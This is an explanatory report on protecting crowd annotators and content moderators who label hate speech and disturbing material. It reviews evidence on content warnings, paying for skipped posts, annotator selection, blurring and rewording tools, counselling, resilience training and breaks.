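These rules leave most of the wording to requesters. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed tasks with sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in universities. Seventeen had worked with hate speech. Each designer talked the researchers through one of their tasks, explaining what they had told workers and what happened afterwards.

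The designers mostly relied on intuition to judge how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet use had hardened the workers and that they were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on how bad it could be.

The designers varied just as much in how they warned workers. Some thought an honest task description was enough. One used keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups" as hints. Others named hate speech outright, or told workers they might feel fear or depression.

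Several designers learned only from workers' complaints that a warning had been inadequate. One remembered a worker who said the content had given him PTSD. Another had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers exaggerated. On one designer's platform, workers who left early never saw the feedback form, although they may have been the most upset. Another designer adapted a survey tool to ask for feedback whenever someone tried to leave.

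Few designers faced any outside check. One company had a department that reviewed every task before launch, but another designer said there would be "no consequences" for ignoring their company's guidelines. All seven academics said their ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules for studies of people, so a statement that a project went through ethics review is weak evidence that anyone checked its warning.

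Many designers worried that warnings would harm the data by putting workers off or influencing their answers. The worry about influence is much less reasonable for hate speech labelling than for a survey of spontaneous opinions, because labelling instructions already have to tell annotators what to look for.

Almost all the designers were in the United States. They were describing their own conduct to researchers interested in worker wellbeing, so actual practice may be worse than they reported.

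### Making warnings specific

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian and colleagues held individual design sessions of about an hour with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three employees of crowd platforms. Participants described their ideal way of disclosing risk, then criticised and changed examples that the researchers had prepared. The examples varied in three ways:

| What varied | Low | Medium | High |
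|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the warning | "Sensitive" or "explicit" label | Category, medium and keywords | Examples and a severity scale |
| Workers' control | No way to opt out | Informed consent | Choice of which types of content to see |
| Designers' control and support | Standard platform template | Warnings they write themselves | Suggestions from an AI system |

Workers wanted concrete details so they could decide what they could handle, but several designers feared that details would drive workers away. The label "sensitive" was also ambiguous. One designer thought it referred to workers' private information, and another thought of Netflix's warnings about nudity, violence and drugs.

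Severity levels in a warning are ambiguous without examples. A hate speech project could define an insult without a slur as mild, a slur or a claim that a group is inferior as moderate, and a call to kill members of the group as extreme. The requester could show a real mild post and describe the extreme level in one sentence, so that people can decline the task without reading its worst material.

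Some experimental evidence also supports keeping the description short. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens*, detailed descriptions of hidden images made people feel worse when they saw the warning screen, but brief descriptions did not.

One platform employee suggested giving workers the odds of seeing a type of harmful content, such as 1 in 100. This is a good idea, but the odds for a single post can be misleading. If one post in 100 threatens murder, someone who labels 100 posts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such threat, and someone who labels 900 will see about nine.

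For the invented project in the previous sections, with 100 posts a day, a warning might read:

> You will read 100 posts a day. We expect 30 to 50 to be abusive, mostly racist insults and slurs. About one post in 100 threatens to kill someone. There are no images. You can skip any post or stop at any time, and we will pay you for skipped posts and for the work you have done.

Some designers liked the idea of software that suggests warnings. One said they would probably follow a suggestion if about nine in ten similar tasks carried a warning. The danger is that if most other requesters had failed to include a warning, the software would suggest that none was needed.

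These sessions help identify what people want, but nobody tested the designs on a live task, so it is unknown whether the designs would change who accepts the work or how the work affects annotators.

### Whether warnings reduce distress

The best evidence on the effects of warnings comes from outside crowd work. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. In their summary, *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, published by Heterodox Academy, they say the studies had over 7,000 participants and that nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

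Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* gives the effect sizes from the 2022 preprint, measured in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional response after seeing the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Emotional response before seeing it | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
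| Comprehension | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but had almost no effect on their distress afterwards. The interval for distress is narrow enough to rule out a substantial average benefit. The evidence on avoidance is less precise and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, comes from five studies, compared with nine for distress. In the published version, Bridgland and colleagues add that warnings sometimes made people more likely to look at the material.

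Young people seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. In a study described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content anyway, saying they were curious. People may overestimate how cautious they will be. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

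Deciding whether to label hundreds of posts for money is different from deciding whether to look at one upsetting passage or image. Annotators may find it easier to refuse, because they can choose another task, or harder, because low pay pressures them to accept whatever is available. Still, requesters should not assume that a warning protects annotators. Designers who leave out warnings for fear of losing workers have little evidence for that fear either.

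Requesters should warn annotators even if the warning doesn't reduce their distress, because people can't give informed consent without knowing what the work involves. A warning also lets annotators plan, for example by doing the work when no children are in the room. Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, but tells students that the warnings won't change their emotional reactions. A requester could say the same on the consent form.

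Consent at the start also has limits, because people don't always know what will upset them. One worker in the co-design sessions saw a violent fight in a task and only then realised that they never wanted to see anyone getting injured. Prolific suggests putting the consent form on the first page, but one designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* also asked workers partway through whether they wanted to continue. The break between batches is a good time to ask, since annotators have just submitted their work and can leave without losing any of it.

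### Skipping posts and leaving early

A right to stop does little for annotators who lose money by using it. One worker told Qian and colleagues that part of a task was so sensitive that it caused them stress, but "I had no option than to complete it". A designer in the interview study told workers that quitting partway would not affect them negatively, but also said they would lose their pay.

Prolific's *Sensitive or disturbing study content* says that participants who give up a reserved place because of a warning won't harm their account. Participants can also leave after starting, but Prolific does not pay them for submissions they withdraw, which it calls "returned". Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* asks researchers to consider partial payment after technical problems or when someone misses part of a longer study. When someone withdraws consent, it asks researchers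 only to delete the data.

In the invented project, 100 posts earn $8.33. If all 100 posts form a single submission, an annotator who stops after 90 can lose the $7.50 they have earned. If the requester pays separately for five batches of 20, the same annotator keeps the pay for 80 posts and loses 83 cents. The requester can prevent that loss too by paying for the unfinished batch. Benbunan-Fich (2023), in *To Pay or Not to Pay*, discusses several ways to handle people who drop out of online studies, including no payment and a fixed partial payment.

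Skipping single posts can also lower an annotator's pay. If a requester pays per label and nothing for skips, an annotator who skips all 40 abusive posts earns $5 instead of $8.33. Some people will label posts they would rather skip because they need the other $3.33.

Annotators can feel pressure to continue because of their ratings, even when the requester pays for skips. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) found that MTurk workers were very concerned about their approval rates, because many requesters accepted only workers with very high ones. Three rejected batches would have put a worker with 100 approved tasks and no earlier rejections below a 98% requirement. On Prolific, rejections lower a participant's score, and participants with too many are removed from the platform.

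Automated quality checks can unintentionally have the same effect. Dementieva and colleagues banned workers for one day if they skipped three pages in a row. This rule catches careless workers, but on an abusive dataset it would also punish someone who had been shown three unbearable posts in a row.

A right to skip posts only works if the requester pays for skipped posts, never rejects work because of them, and doesn't count them towards automatic bans. Paying for skips need not cost much. If annotators skip 5% of the posts, collecting all 24,300 judgements would add about $107 to the $2,025 labelling cost. Some annotators might skip posts to get paid without labelling them, but a requester can check for this by comparing how often they skip harmless and abusive posts.

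Annotators should not have to explain why they skipped a post. A participant in *Best practices for supporting researchers’ mental health in emotionally demanding research* said that when a speaker at a presentation invites upset people to leave the room, anyone who leaves reveals something about themselves. The participant preferred to invite everyone to take a break for any reason. Similarly, a single skip button could cover posts that are unclear, in the wrong language or too upsetting.

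Skips also affect the dataset. If the annotators most upset by the worst posts skip them, people who mind those posts less will label them instead. The requester should record how often people skip each post and never count a skip as a vote for "harmless".

### Choosing annotators

If requesters ask about mental illness to keep vulnerable people away from abusive content, people who need the money have a reason to hide a diagnosis, and those who disclose one give private medical information to a stranger and lose paid work. The question might also exclude many people, since *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* notes that MTurk workers often had mental health problems.

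A screening questionnaire would also produce many errors. At the accuracy that Köse and colleagues cite for the PHQ-9, if one in ten applicants were depressed, the requester would turn away more people without depression than with it. It is unclear whether screening would exclude the right people, because none of the studies of moderators measured their health before they started the work.

Experience isn't a reliable guide to who can safely do this work. One platform employee described restricting tasks about self-harm to experts, and thought people who worked in fields such as counter-terrorism would be better prepared. They may be, but their earlier work may also have harmed them. One designer worried that workers who become numb to the material pay less attention to their own wellbeing.

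A private self-check avoids many of these problems. The requester lists the types of content and asks people to consider whether any is close to something they have experienced. Nobody records the answers, and anyone can choose a different task at the same hourly rate. Since people may discover their limits only later, they should be able to change their minds. Qian and colleagues recommend that platforms, too, let workers revisit their preferences.

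The alternative to a harmful question must not leave workers worse off. One platform employee suggested letting workers who refuse a harmful question answer five extra harmless ones for the same pay. If all the questions take equally long, they would do five times the work for that pay.

However, letting people opt out can make the labels worse. Members of a targeted group are often the best judges of abuse against it, for example when deciding whether a slur is hostile or friendly, but they may also be hurt the most by it. One worker who had been harmed by racist content thought it especially important for platforms to enforce a preference not to see it. If many people like this worker opt out, most of the people labeling racist posts will be those less affected by them.

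Suppose 100 people in a pool of 1,000 belong to the group targeted by the abuse, and half of them accept the task, compared with 80% of everyone else. The group's share of annotators then falls from 10% to 6.5%. With three judgements per post, the chance that at least one comes from a group member falls from 27% to 18%.

Two designers interviewed for *Locating Risk* chose not to use the available filters. One wanted to include marginalised people. The other did not limit the task to people who had opted in to sensitive content, because they wanted workers who were "sensitive to a particular extent". The second designer's choice is hard to justify, since people had not agreed to see the material and the designer wanted them partly because it might affect them.

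Inviting group members openly is better, but it also raises privacy problems. MTurk's policy prohibited requesters from collecting demographic information to profile workers. A platform that already holds this information can send the invitations itself, but anyone who accepts a task open only to gay annotators still reveals their sexuality to the requester.

Requesters also need to avoid giving a few group members most of the work of labelling abusive posts. If three of the invented project's 27 annotators belong to the group, and the requester wants a group member to judge each of the 10,800 posts, those three must label 3,600 posts each instead of the usual 900. The requester would need 12 group members to keep to 900 each.

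The three could instead make the third judgement on the 2,700 posts on which the first two annotators disagreed, or 900 each. These posts may be more abusive than average, so the three may need a lower daily limit. The three would also miss posts that both of the first annotators misread in the same way. To catch these mistakes, the requester could recruit a fourth group member to check a random sample of the posts on which the first two agreed.

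## Blurring, greying and rewording the material

A requester can also show annotators a milder version of the material. In 2019, Facebook began letting its moderators blur images and mute sound, as Das, Dang and Lease note in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020). People who use such tools often say the tools help, but the two largest experiments found no improvement in mood. Some changes to the material also make labels much less accurate.

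### What each change removes

Greyscale removes colour but leaves shapes and edges, so blood is still visible but no longer red. Blur removes fine detail. The usual method, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and averaging over a wider area removes more detail. A moderate blur can hide a wound or a facial expression but leave the outline of a body.

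Annotators can't undo a fixed blur, but they can reduce an adjustable one with a slider, or clear a small area by clicking on it or hovering over it. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail. Muting a video removes screams, but also any spoken threats or slurs. Other filters make a photograph less realistic by turning it into a drawing or cartoon.

For text, software can cover the name of the group under attack or replace an insult with a milder phrase. It can also let the annotator click to see the original.

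### Early tests of greyscale and blur

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) evaluated greyscale and blur with Google moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks. For the next two weeks, 76 of them reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred ones. They could switch an image back to colour, or lift the blur by holding the mouse over it.

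The moderators filled in a mood questionnaire after each fortnight. It scores positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, separately from negative ones, such as nervousness. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, while negative mood did not change significantly with either. Moderators said greyscale softened the images but blur was frustrating to work with.

The study compared each moderator only with their own earlier score, so the rise could have come from a milder queue in the second fortnight or from moderators expecting greyscale to help. Later papers also differ on whether the blur made moderators less accurate.

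In *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018), Dang, Riedl and Lease asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to classify it correctly, and built a set of blurred displays to find out. Das and colleagues then tested six designs on MTurk. Each worker used one design to classify nine images: three sexual, three violent or gory, and three safe. The task and a survey about wellbeing took about 14 minutes. The last column below shows how many workers agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by this work.

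| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear an area | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear an area | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The strong fixed blur caused between two and three extra mistakes per nine images. The three adjustable designs had no significant effect on accuracy, and none of the designs had a significant effect on speed. Workers who used the hover design scored significantly lower for exhaustion than those who saw unblurred images, and workers with the slider had a more positive mood. Negative mood was about the same in all six groups. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design.

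Judging by the percentages, only 30 to 38 people used each design, and with so many measures of wellbeing, one or two differences could easily be due to chance. For the exhaustion questions, people who had seen nine images also had to imagine doing this as a job. The Google moderators found the blur frustrating over two weeks, even though they could also lift it by hovering.

### A larger test with images

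Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, ran two larger studies on MTurk. Participants read rules modelled on Facebook's, then decided whether each of 32 images broke one of them. Twenty-four images showed disturbing content such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. The other eight were neutral or ambiguous.

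In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see all the images unaltered, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. The whole procedure took about 35 minutes.

Neither change helped. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts in all three groups. People who saw unaltered images had the fewest intrusions, though this could be due to chance. Blur increased intrusions by an estimated 42%, but the confidence interval runs from 6% fewer to 112% more.

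A small study can miss a real benefit, so the researchers also calculated how strongly their data supported "no difference". For mood and anxiety, the data were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if the display made no difference as if it made one. That ratio depends on how large a difference one assumes, and a slight benefit is still possible.

In the second study, 365 people chose their own display. Seventy per cent chose unaltered images, 16% greyscale and 14% blur. Those who chose altered images did no better on mood or anxiety. They had about as many intrusions (8.8 in five minutes, compared with 9.2) but found them more distressing.

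The researchers suspect that easily upset people were more likely to choose altered images, which would explain the extra distress. If so, the altered images may have protected them, since their mood fell no further than other people's. The first study makes a protective effect less likely, because it found no benefit when people were assigned a display at random.

About two-thirds of participants who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, still said it made the task less impactful. If a requester only asks whether blurring helps, annotators may therefore say it does even when their mood is no better.

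One possible explanation is that people imagine the details they can't see. Participants in the blur groups said they put a lot of effort into doing this, but the researchers did not test whether it cancelled out any benefit of blurring.

Altering the images barely changed accuracy. Participants in the first study identified an average of 13.56 of the 14 clear violations when the images were unaltered, 13.45 when they were blurred and 13.43 when they were in greyscale. But the researchers had replaced or re-blurred any image that people could not recognise in a trial, and they excluded participants who misjudged more than three of the clear violations. This shows that a light blur need not affect accuracy on obvious cases. It doesn't contradict the large losses in accuracy that Das and colleagues found with heavier blur.

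Like the Google test, the two studies found that greyscale and fixed blur leave negative mood unchanged, but they don't support its finding that greyscale improves positive mood. Lewitzka and colleagues did not test a blur that people can adjust for each image, so the hover and slider designs remain more promising than a fixed blur.

### Altered video

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, showed MTurk workers ten clips of car crashes, each 10 to 15 seconds long and without visible injuries. Workers answered three questions about each clip, on the weather, the location and the number of cars. Forty people saw each of these versions:

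| Display | Correct answers out of 30 | Negative emotions that rose significantly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.4 | 6 |
| Greyscale | 21.1 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.0 | 5 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 0 |

The cartoon filter seems best for mood, but people gave 41% fewer correct answers with it. The evidence on mood is also weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues tested the change in mood within each group but did not compare the changes between groups. An emotion can rise by similar amounts in two groups even if the rise is statistically significant in only one.

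A drawing-style filter did better in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), where it reduced negative emotions and people could still interpret the images. However, professionals who work with such images need to inspect every detail of the originals. Participants suggested viewing the filtered image first to prepare for the original. This may help less than it seems, since trigger warnings also give people time to prepare but have almost no effect on their distress afterwards.

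Hiding the worst part of a picture can make it more upsetting for some viewers. In a pilot reported in *Gross!* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 18 people watched six- to eight-second clips, including a fish being cut up and a clown from a horror film. A black box over the fish or the clown reduced disgust and fear on average, but three people found it worse than the original because it made them imagine what was underneath. Some participants said sound caused much of their reaction, which is a reason to offer a mute button as well as a visual filter. None of the experiments described here tested muting or smaller images separately.

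### Rewording hate speech

The force of a hateful comment comes mostly from its meaning, so changing its appearance does little. The tool in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the words instead. It covers the group that a comment attacks and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", it covered "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment".

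They modelled the tool on altered images and video. They cite the car-crash experiment as evidence that blur keeps accuracy comparable, but people in that experiment gave a fifth fewer correct answers with blur.

In a simulated moderation task, 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, decided whether to keep or delete each of 100 Korean news comments and rated how hateful it was. Half of the comments were hateful. The participants were split into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, and one saw them with softer wording. The last group saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

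| Result | Original | Target hidden | Softer wording | Both, with originals on click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in mood score (scale of −24 to 24) | 10.05 | 7.95 | 10.15 | 10.65 |
| Average severity given to hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Time taken | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 26 minutes | 25 minutes |

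Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and neither differed significantly between groups after the task. Yet 75% of participants asked about the softer wording agreed that it protected their mental wellbeing, and 45% of those asked about hidden targets agreed that hiding them did. In interviews, some said the changes kept them from being drawn into the commenters' hostility. Participants were less positive about the buttons that revealed the originals, with only 35% agreeing that being able to see the original wording protected them and 55% disagreeing.

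With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in mood, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the tool. Park and colleagues suggest that people lost some of the benefit because they spent longer on each softened comment and had to work out what it originally said. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, because the group that saw comments with the targets hidden was as fast as the control group, and its mood was not significantly better either.

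Park and colleagues also say the tool slightly increased the share of hateful comments that people deleted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures imply that the group with both changes deleted about 13% of the harmless comments, compared with 4% in the control group. If the effect is real, people may simply have become more willing to delete comments of any kind. One participant who saw the softer wording said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment.

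In the invented project from earlier sections, labelling takes 135 hours and costs $2,025. If softer wording slowed annotators as much as it did here, the same work would take 195 hours and cost $2,925. If the requester paid per post and did not raise the rate, hourly pay would instead fall from $15 to about $10.40.

### When the offensive words decide the label

In hate speech, the words that upset an annotator are often the evidence for the label. One participant in Park and colleagues' experiment said she would not have called the comment about Korea's downfall hate speech if it had blamed criminals instead of women. Another pointed out that "incompetent" can be a fair opinion or an attack, depending on who it describes.

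Slurs are an even bigger problem because each names a group and insults it in the same word. The tool covered some slurs and replaced others with neutral names. When participants reviewed their decisions in the interviews, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often ones in which the tool had hidden a slur.

Softer wording can also change labels when annotators make no obvious mistakes. Park and colleagues interpret the lower severity ratings as a sign that the tool made the comments less hateful to read. In a dataset of severity scores, however, that drop of about a third of a point is an error, because users will still see the original post. If only some annotators see the softer wording, their lower ratings could look like real disagreement with the others.

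Rewording also requires finding the words to change. Park and colleagues used comments in which people had already marked the targets and offensive phrases. GPT-4o wrote ten alternatives for each comment, and two of the researchers chose the best three. A requester with new posts would need a program to find the offensive phrases, and it would probably miss coded insults and soften some friendly uses of slurs.

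Annotators can also take a covered word as a clue that the program found something, so Park and colleagues altered ordinary words in the harmless comments too.

Letting annotators see the original helps them judge the material but removes part of the protection. Half of the interviewed participants who had this option said they used it often because they could not decide otherwise. One participant avoided the originals to reduce stress and revealed the offensive wording only twice.

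### Choosing a display

Moderators' main objection to these tools is that they make accurate work harder. Lewitzka and colleagues cite reports of this from moderators and note that some employers expect 98% accuracy. A press report quoted by Das and colleagues describes moderators who have to pause, rewind and zoom in to see what is happening, so they need more detail than a blurred image shows. In the second 2026 study, 51% of the MTurk workers who chose unaltered images said they did so to be accurate. If a requester rejects work for mistakes, annotators have a good reason to turn the protection off.

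The argument for offering the tools anyway is that having control over the display may itself reduce stress. A psychologist at Facebook said that having such settings helps. Results are discouraging when annotators choose only once, at the start, so letting them change the display for each item makes more sense.

Greyscale is the easiest change to offer, since any loss of accuracy in the experiments was small. It should be optional, because colour sometimes decides the label, for example when an annotator must tell blood from spilled oil. A blur that lifts on hover suits broad questions, such as whether an image contains nudity or gore. It works poorly for text-heavy memes, because annotators would have to uncover most of the image to read them. A fixed blur or cartoon filter is usable only when annotators can answer the question from the outlines.

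Softened text may work for sorting posts by topic. Annotators labeling hate speech or its severity should see the original words before they decide. A requester who is unsure can randomly assign annotators to the original or altered display, give both groups the same posts with known labels, and compare their mistakes.

Most of these tests were much shorter than real work. Lee and colleagues' workers watched at most two and a half minutes of footage, and Lewitzka and colleagues' participants saw 32 images, while a moderator may assess 700 to 2,000 items a day. The gap is smaller for crowd annotators, since reading 100 comments in 18 minutes is similar to the 33-minute workday in the invented project. But those annotators would return for nine days, and none of the MTurk experiments described here continued into a second day. Over a longer project, a small benefit might add up, or annotators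 might tire of uncovering every image and turn the blur off.

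## Breaks, counselling and coping techniques

Altering abusive material hasn't reliably protected people's mood, so employers also try to help moderators recover from what they have seen. They may offer paid time for wellness activities, counselling, peer groups, resilience training or periods on other work. Most evidence on these measures comes from surveys without a comparison group, and almost none concerns crowd annotators.

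### Resilience training

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, runs a resilience programme for its moderators. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Mental health professionals and trained coaches led the sessions during paid shift time, and attendance was 80% to 90%. Themes included calming the nervous system, music, teamwork and "visuospatial gaming". The sessions relied more on role play, games and discussion than on teaching.

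The researchers surveyed staff every six months and sorted the answers by time in the job. All 311 moderators in the study answered once in their first three months and again after 5 to 10 months. Only 131 also answered after 11 to 16 months. These are the average scores of those 131:

| Measure | About 2 months in the job | About 8 months | About 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.19 | 20.44 | 21.16 |
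| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10 to 50) | 45.18 | 44.56 | 43.63 |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.74 | 35.14 | 34.87 |

Secondary traumatic stress stayed roughly flat. The rise of about one point could be due to chance, and the data fit anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 2.7 points. The other three measures worsened by small but statistically significant amounts between the first and last surveys. Burnout scores rose, although the abstract describes a "decline" in burnout.

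Savio and colleagues also describe burnout as stable for the first six months, but this holds only for the 131 people in the table, whose early rise was not statistically significant. Among all 311 moderators, burnout rose by 1.15 points between the first two surveys (p < 0.001).

People missing from the third survey may explain part of this difference. The 180 moderators without a third survey had an average burnout score of 19.4 at their second (calculated by subtraction), compared with 17.7 for the others. Some had joined too late to reach a third survey, and others may have quit or ignored it, but the researchers did not track which. If the most exhausted moderators left, the scores of those who stayed would look fairly stable even if the training did nothing.

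The study had no control group, because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold support from people at risk. They instead point out that TaskUs moderators scored higher for resilience than ambulance staff and soldiers had in other studies. But TaskUs tests applicants for traits that should help them cope with the job, so it may have hired people who were already resilient. The moderators' resilience was also highest at the first survey, when they had received the least training.

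A study like this can show that the average moderator who stayed for about a year did not develop severe secondary trauma, but not that the training was the reason. The ethical objection is reasonable but still allows some comparisons. TaskUs could start the training a few months later in some randomly chosen teams, or compare two versions of it, as the researchers suggest. Outside researchers should run that trial, since everyone who wrote this paper works for TaskUs.

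### Counselling and confidentiality

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco asked moderators at a single company about its wellbeing service. Of the 159 who answered, 109 used it at least occasionally. They had significantly lower secondary trauma scores than the others, but their distress and general wellbeing did not differ significantly.

The results for secondary trauma and distress are similar. The *p*-value was 0.036 for secondary trauma and, judging by the published test statistic, about 0.07 for distress. People who scored high on one questionnaire also tended to score high on the other, so both results may reflect a single weak association that narrowly met the usual significance threshold for trauma but not for distress.

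An earlier survey by Spence and colleagues found no significant link between service use and mental health. Counselling could still help, because people often seek it when they feel bad. If counselling lowers a person's distress score by four points, but those who seek it start four points higher than their colleagues, a survey would find no difference between users and non-users.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Moderators with considerate managers may find it easier to leave their desks for an appointment, and having such managers may itself make them less distressed. Spence and DeMarco also grouped occasional and frequent users of counselling together, so they could not tell whether regular counselling did more than a single visit.

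Worry about confidentiality had a much clearer link with poor mental health. The 49 moderators who were at least somewhat worried had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. They may have held back in sessions and so benefited less from them. But distressed people also have more to hide, and a badly run workplace could cause both the distress and the mistrust.

All 15 African moderators interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. Mistrust over confidentiality was one problem. One moderator had heard of a colleague who stopped discussing private matters with the therapist after something leaked. One moderator said a therapist had asked which part of an image was the worst, which meant imagining it all over again. Another counted at most two therapists for more than 200 people on a shift. Even with 20-minute sessions, the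 two could see no more than 42 people a day.

Abdelkadir and colleagues chose interviewees partly for how detailed their survey answers were, so moderators with many complaints may be over-represented. Still, a shortage of therapists is a problem whatever other moderators think of the service. The interviewees wanted therapists from an outside company, who would have less reason to fear the moderators' managers.

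The moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study were more positive. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Feeling valued is a benefit, but a company should not treat it as evidence that symptoms have improved.

### Coping styles and support from colleagues

Training programmes often try to change how people cope with stress. Researchers distinguish problem-focused coping, which means acting on the cause of the stress, from emotion-focused coping, which means trying to ease the feelings it produces. Avoidant coping includes denial, giving up and using alcohol or drugs.

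Two studies, one by Spence and DeMarco and one by Gauthier and colleagues, found that moderators who relied more on avoidant coping had worse symptoms. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, which included other technology workers, avoidant coping also predicted worse PTSD and depression scores three months later. As with their finding on negative thoughts, this may be because people who were already ill stayed ill. Avoidance is also itself a symptom of PTSD.

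The results for the other two styles are inconsistent. Spence and DeMarco linked problem-focused coping to better scores on all three of their measures, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link with PTSD or depression in their international sample. They found no significant link for emotion-focused coping either. Spence and DeMarco contradict themselves on emotion-focused coping, linking it to lower distress in one sentence and to higher distress in the next.

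Spence and DeMarco suggest training moderators in problem-focused coping, which means acting on the cause of stress. Moderators can only do this if their job lets them. Someone who must review whatever arrives, and can't ask for a different queue, can only try to feel better about the work. The link between problem-focused coping and better mental health may therefore be partly due to better jobs. For crowd annotators, a skip button that doesn't reduce pay may support this kind of coping more than training does.

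Talking to other people looks promising too. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who felt more connected to others, and those who had told more people about their job, had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. The American sample showed no significant link. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, cites a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not less distressed. Again, distressed people may withdraw from others, which would produce the same pattern.

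Colleagues matter more when secrecy clauses stop moderators from discussing their work with friends and family. Pendse and colleagues recommend paying current and former workers, who already understand the work, to act as peer supporters. The risk is that someone describes a disturbing video in detail to a peer who hasn't seen it. A simple rule would be to discuss how the work feels but not what the material contained.

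### Rotation and breaks

Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content. This adds variety, but a moderator who moves from racist posts to violent videos still sees abusive material every day. If daily exposure is the main problem, as some of the surveys suggest, rotating people to harmless work would make more sense. Gauthier and colleagues think moderators may need weeks or months away from distressing content, but neither group tested a rotation schedule.

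Rotation can also fail to give annotators a break, because employers do not fully control what arrives in a queue. Savio and colleagues report that TaskUs teams assigned to milder content still periodically received outright harmful material.

Pendse and colleagues suggest varied assignments for red-teamers, who prompt AI models to produce harmful output. They draw on research on social workers, in which varied caseloads were meant to keep people from feeling that their work was repetitive and had little effect. That is a good reason to vary the work, but it concerns burnout more than trauma.

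Park and colleagues say researchers still need to find the best frequency and length of breaks. What people do during a break may also matter. In a study summarised by Savio and colleagues, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring images and videos during breaks from a simulated moderation task. Moderators with at least two years' experience reported higher stress.

Cook and colleagues suggest that years of exposure had caused compassion fatigue, a reduced capacity to care about others, and that the pleasant material put further strain on that capacity. This is a possible explanation for the surprising result, but it needs to be tested separately. Until then, requesters should not assume that filling annotators' breaks with pictures of baby animals will help.

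Letting people choose how to spend a break seems safer. One of the African moderators wanted to watch football highlights or listen to music after seeing something bad, but the employer blocked YouTube. Crowd annotators working at home have this freedom if they can afford to stop working.

### Imagining bulletproof glass

Several guides advise journalists to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Pendse and colleagues gave red-teamers the same advice in 2025. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested the technique on 202 MTurk workers.

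Participants did much the same task as in Lewitzka and colleagues' blurring experiments, including the five-minute count of intrusions. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to imagine a very thick pane of bulletproof glass in front of each image. They first described what the glass would look like at their own desk and received three reminders during the task.

| Average result | With imagined glass | Without |
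|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in five minutes | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Anxiety before and after (6 to 24) | 9.4 to 14.2 | 9.1 to 14.3 |
| Negative mood before and after (10 to 50) | 12.6 to 17.7 | 12.1 to 17.5 |
| Vividness of intrusions (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Distress from intrusions (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The glass made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or the number of intrusions. For these outcomes, the data were about 3.5 to 6 times as likely if the exercise had no effect as if it had one.

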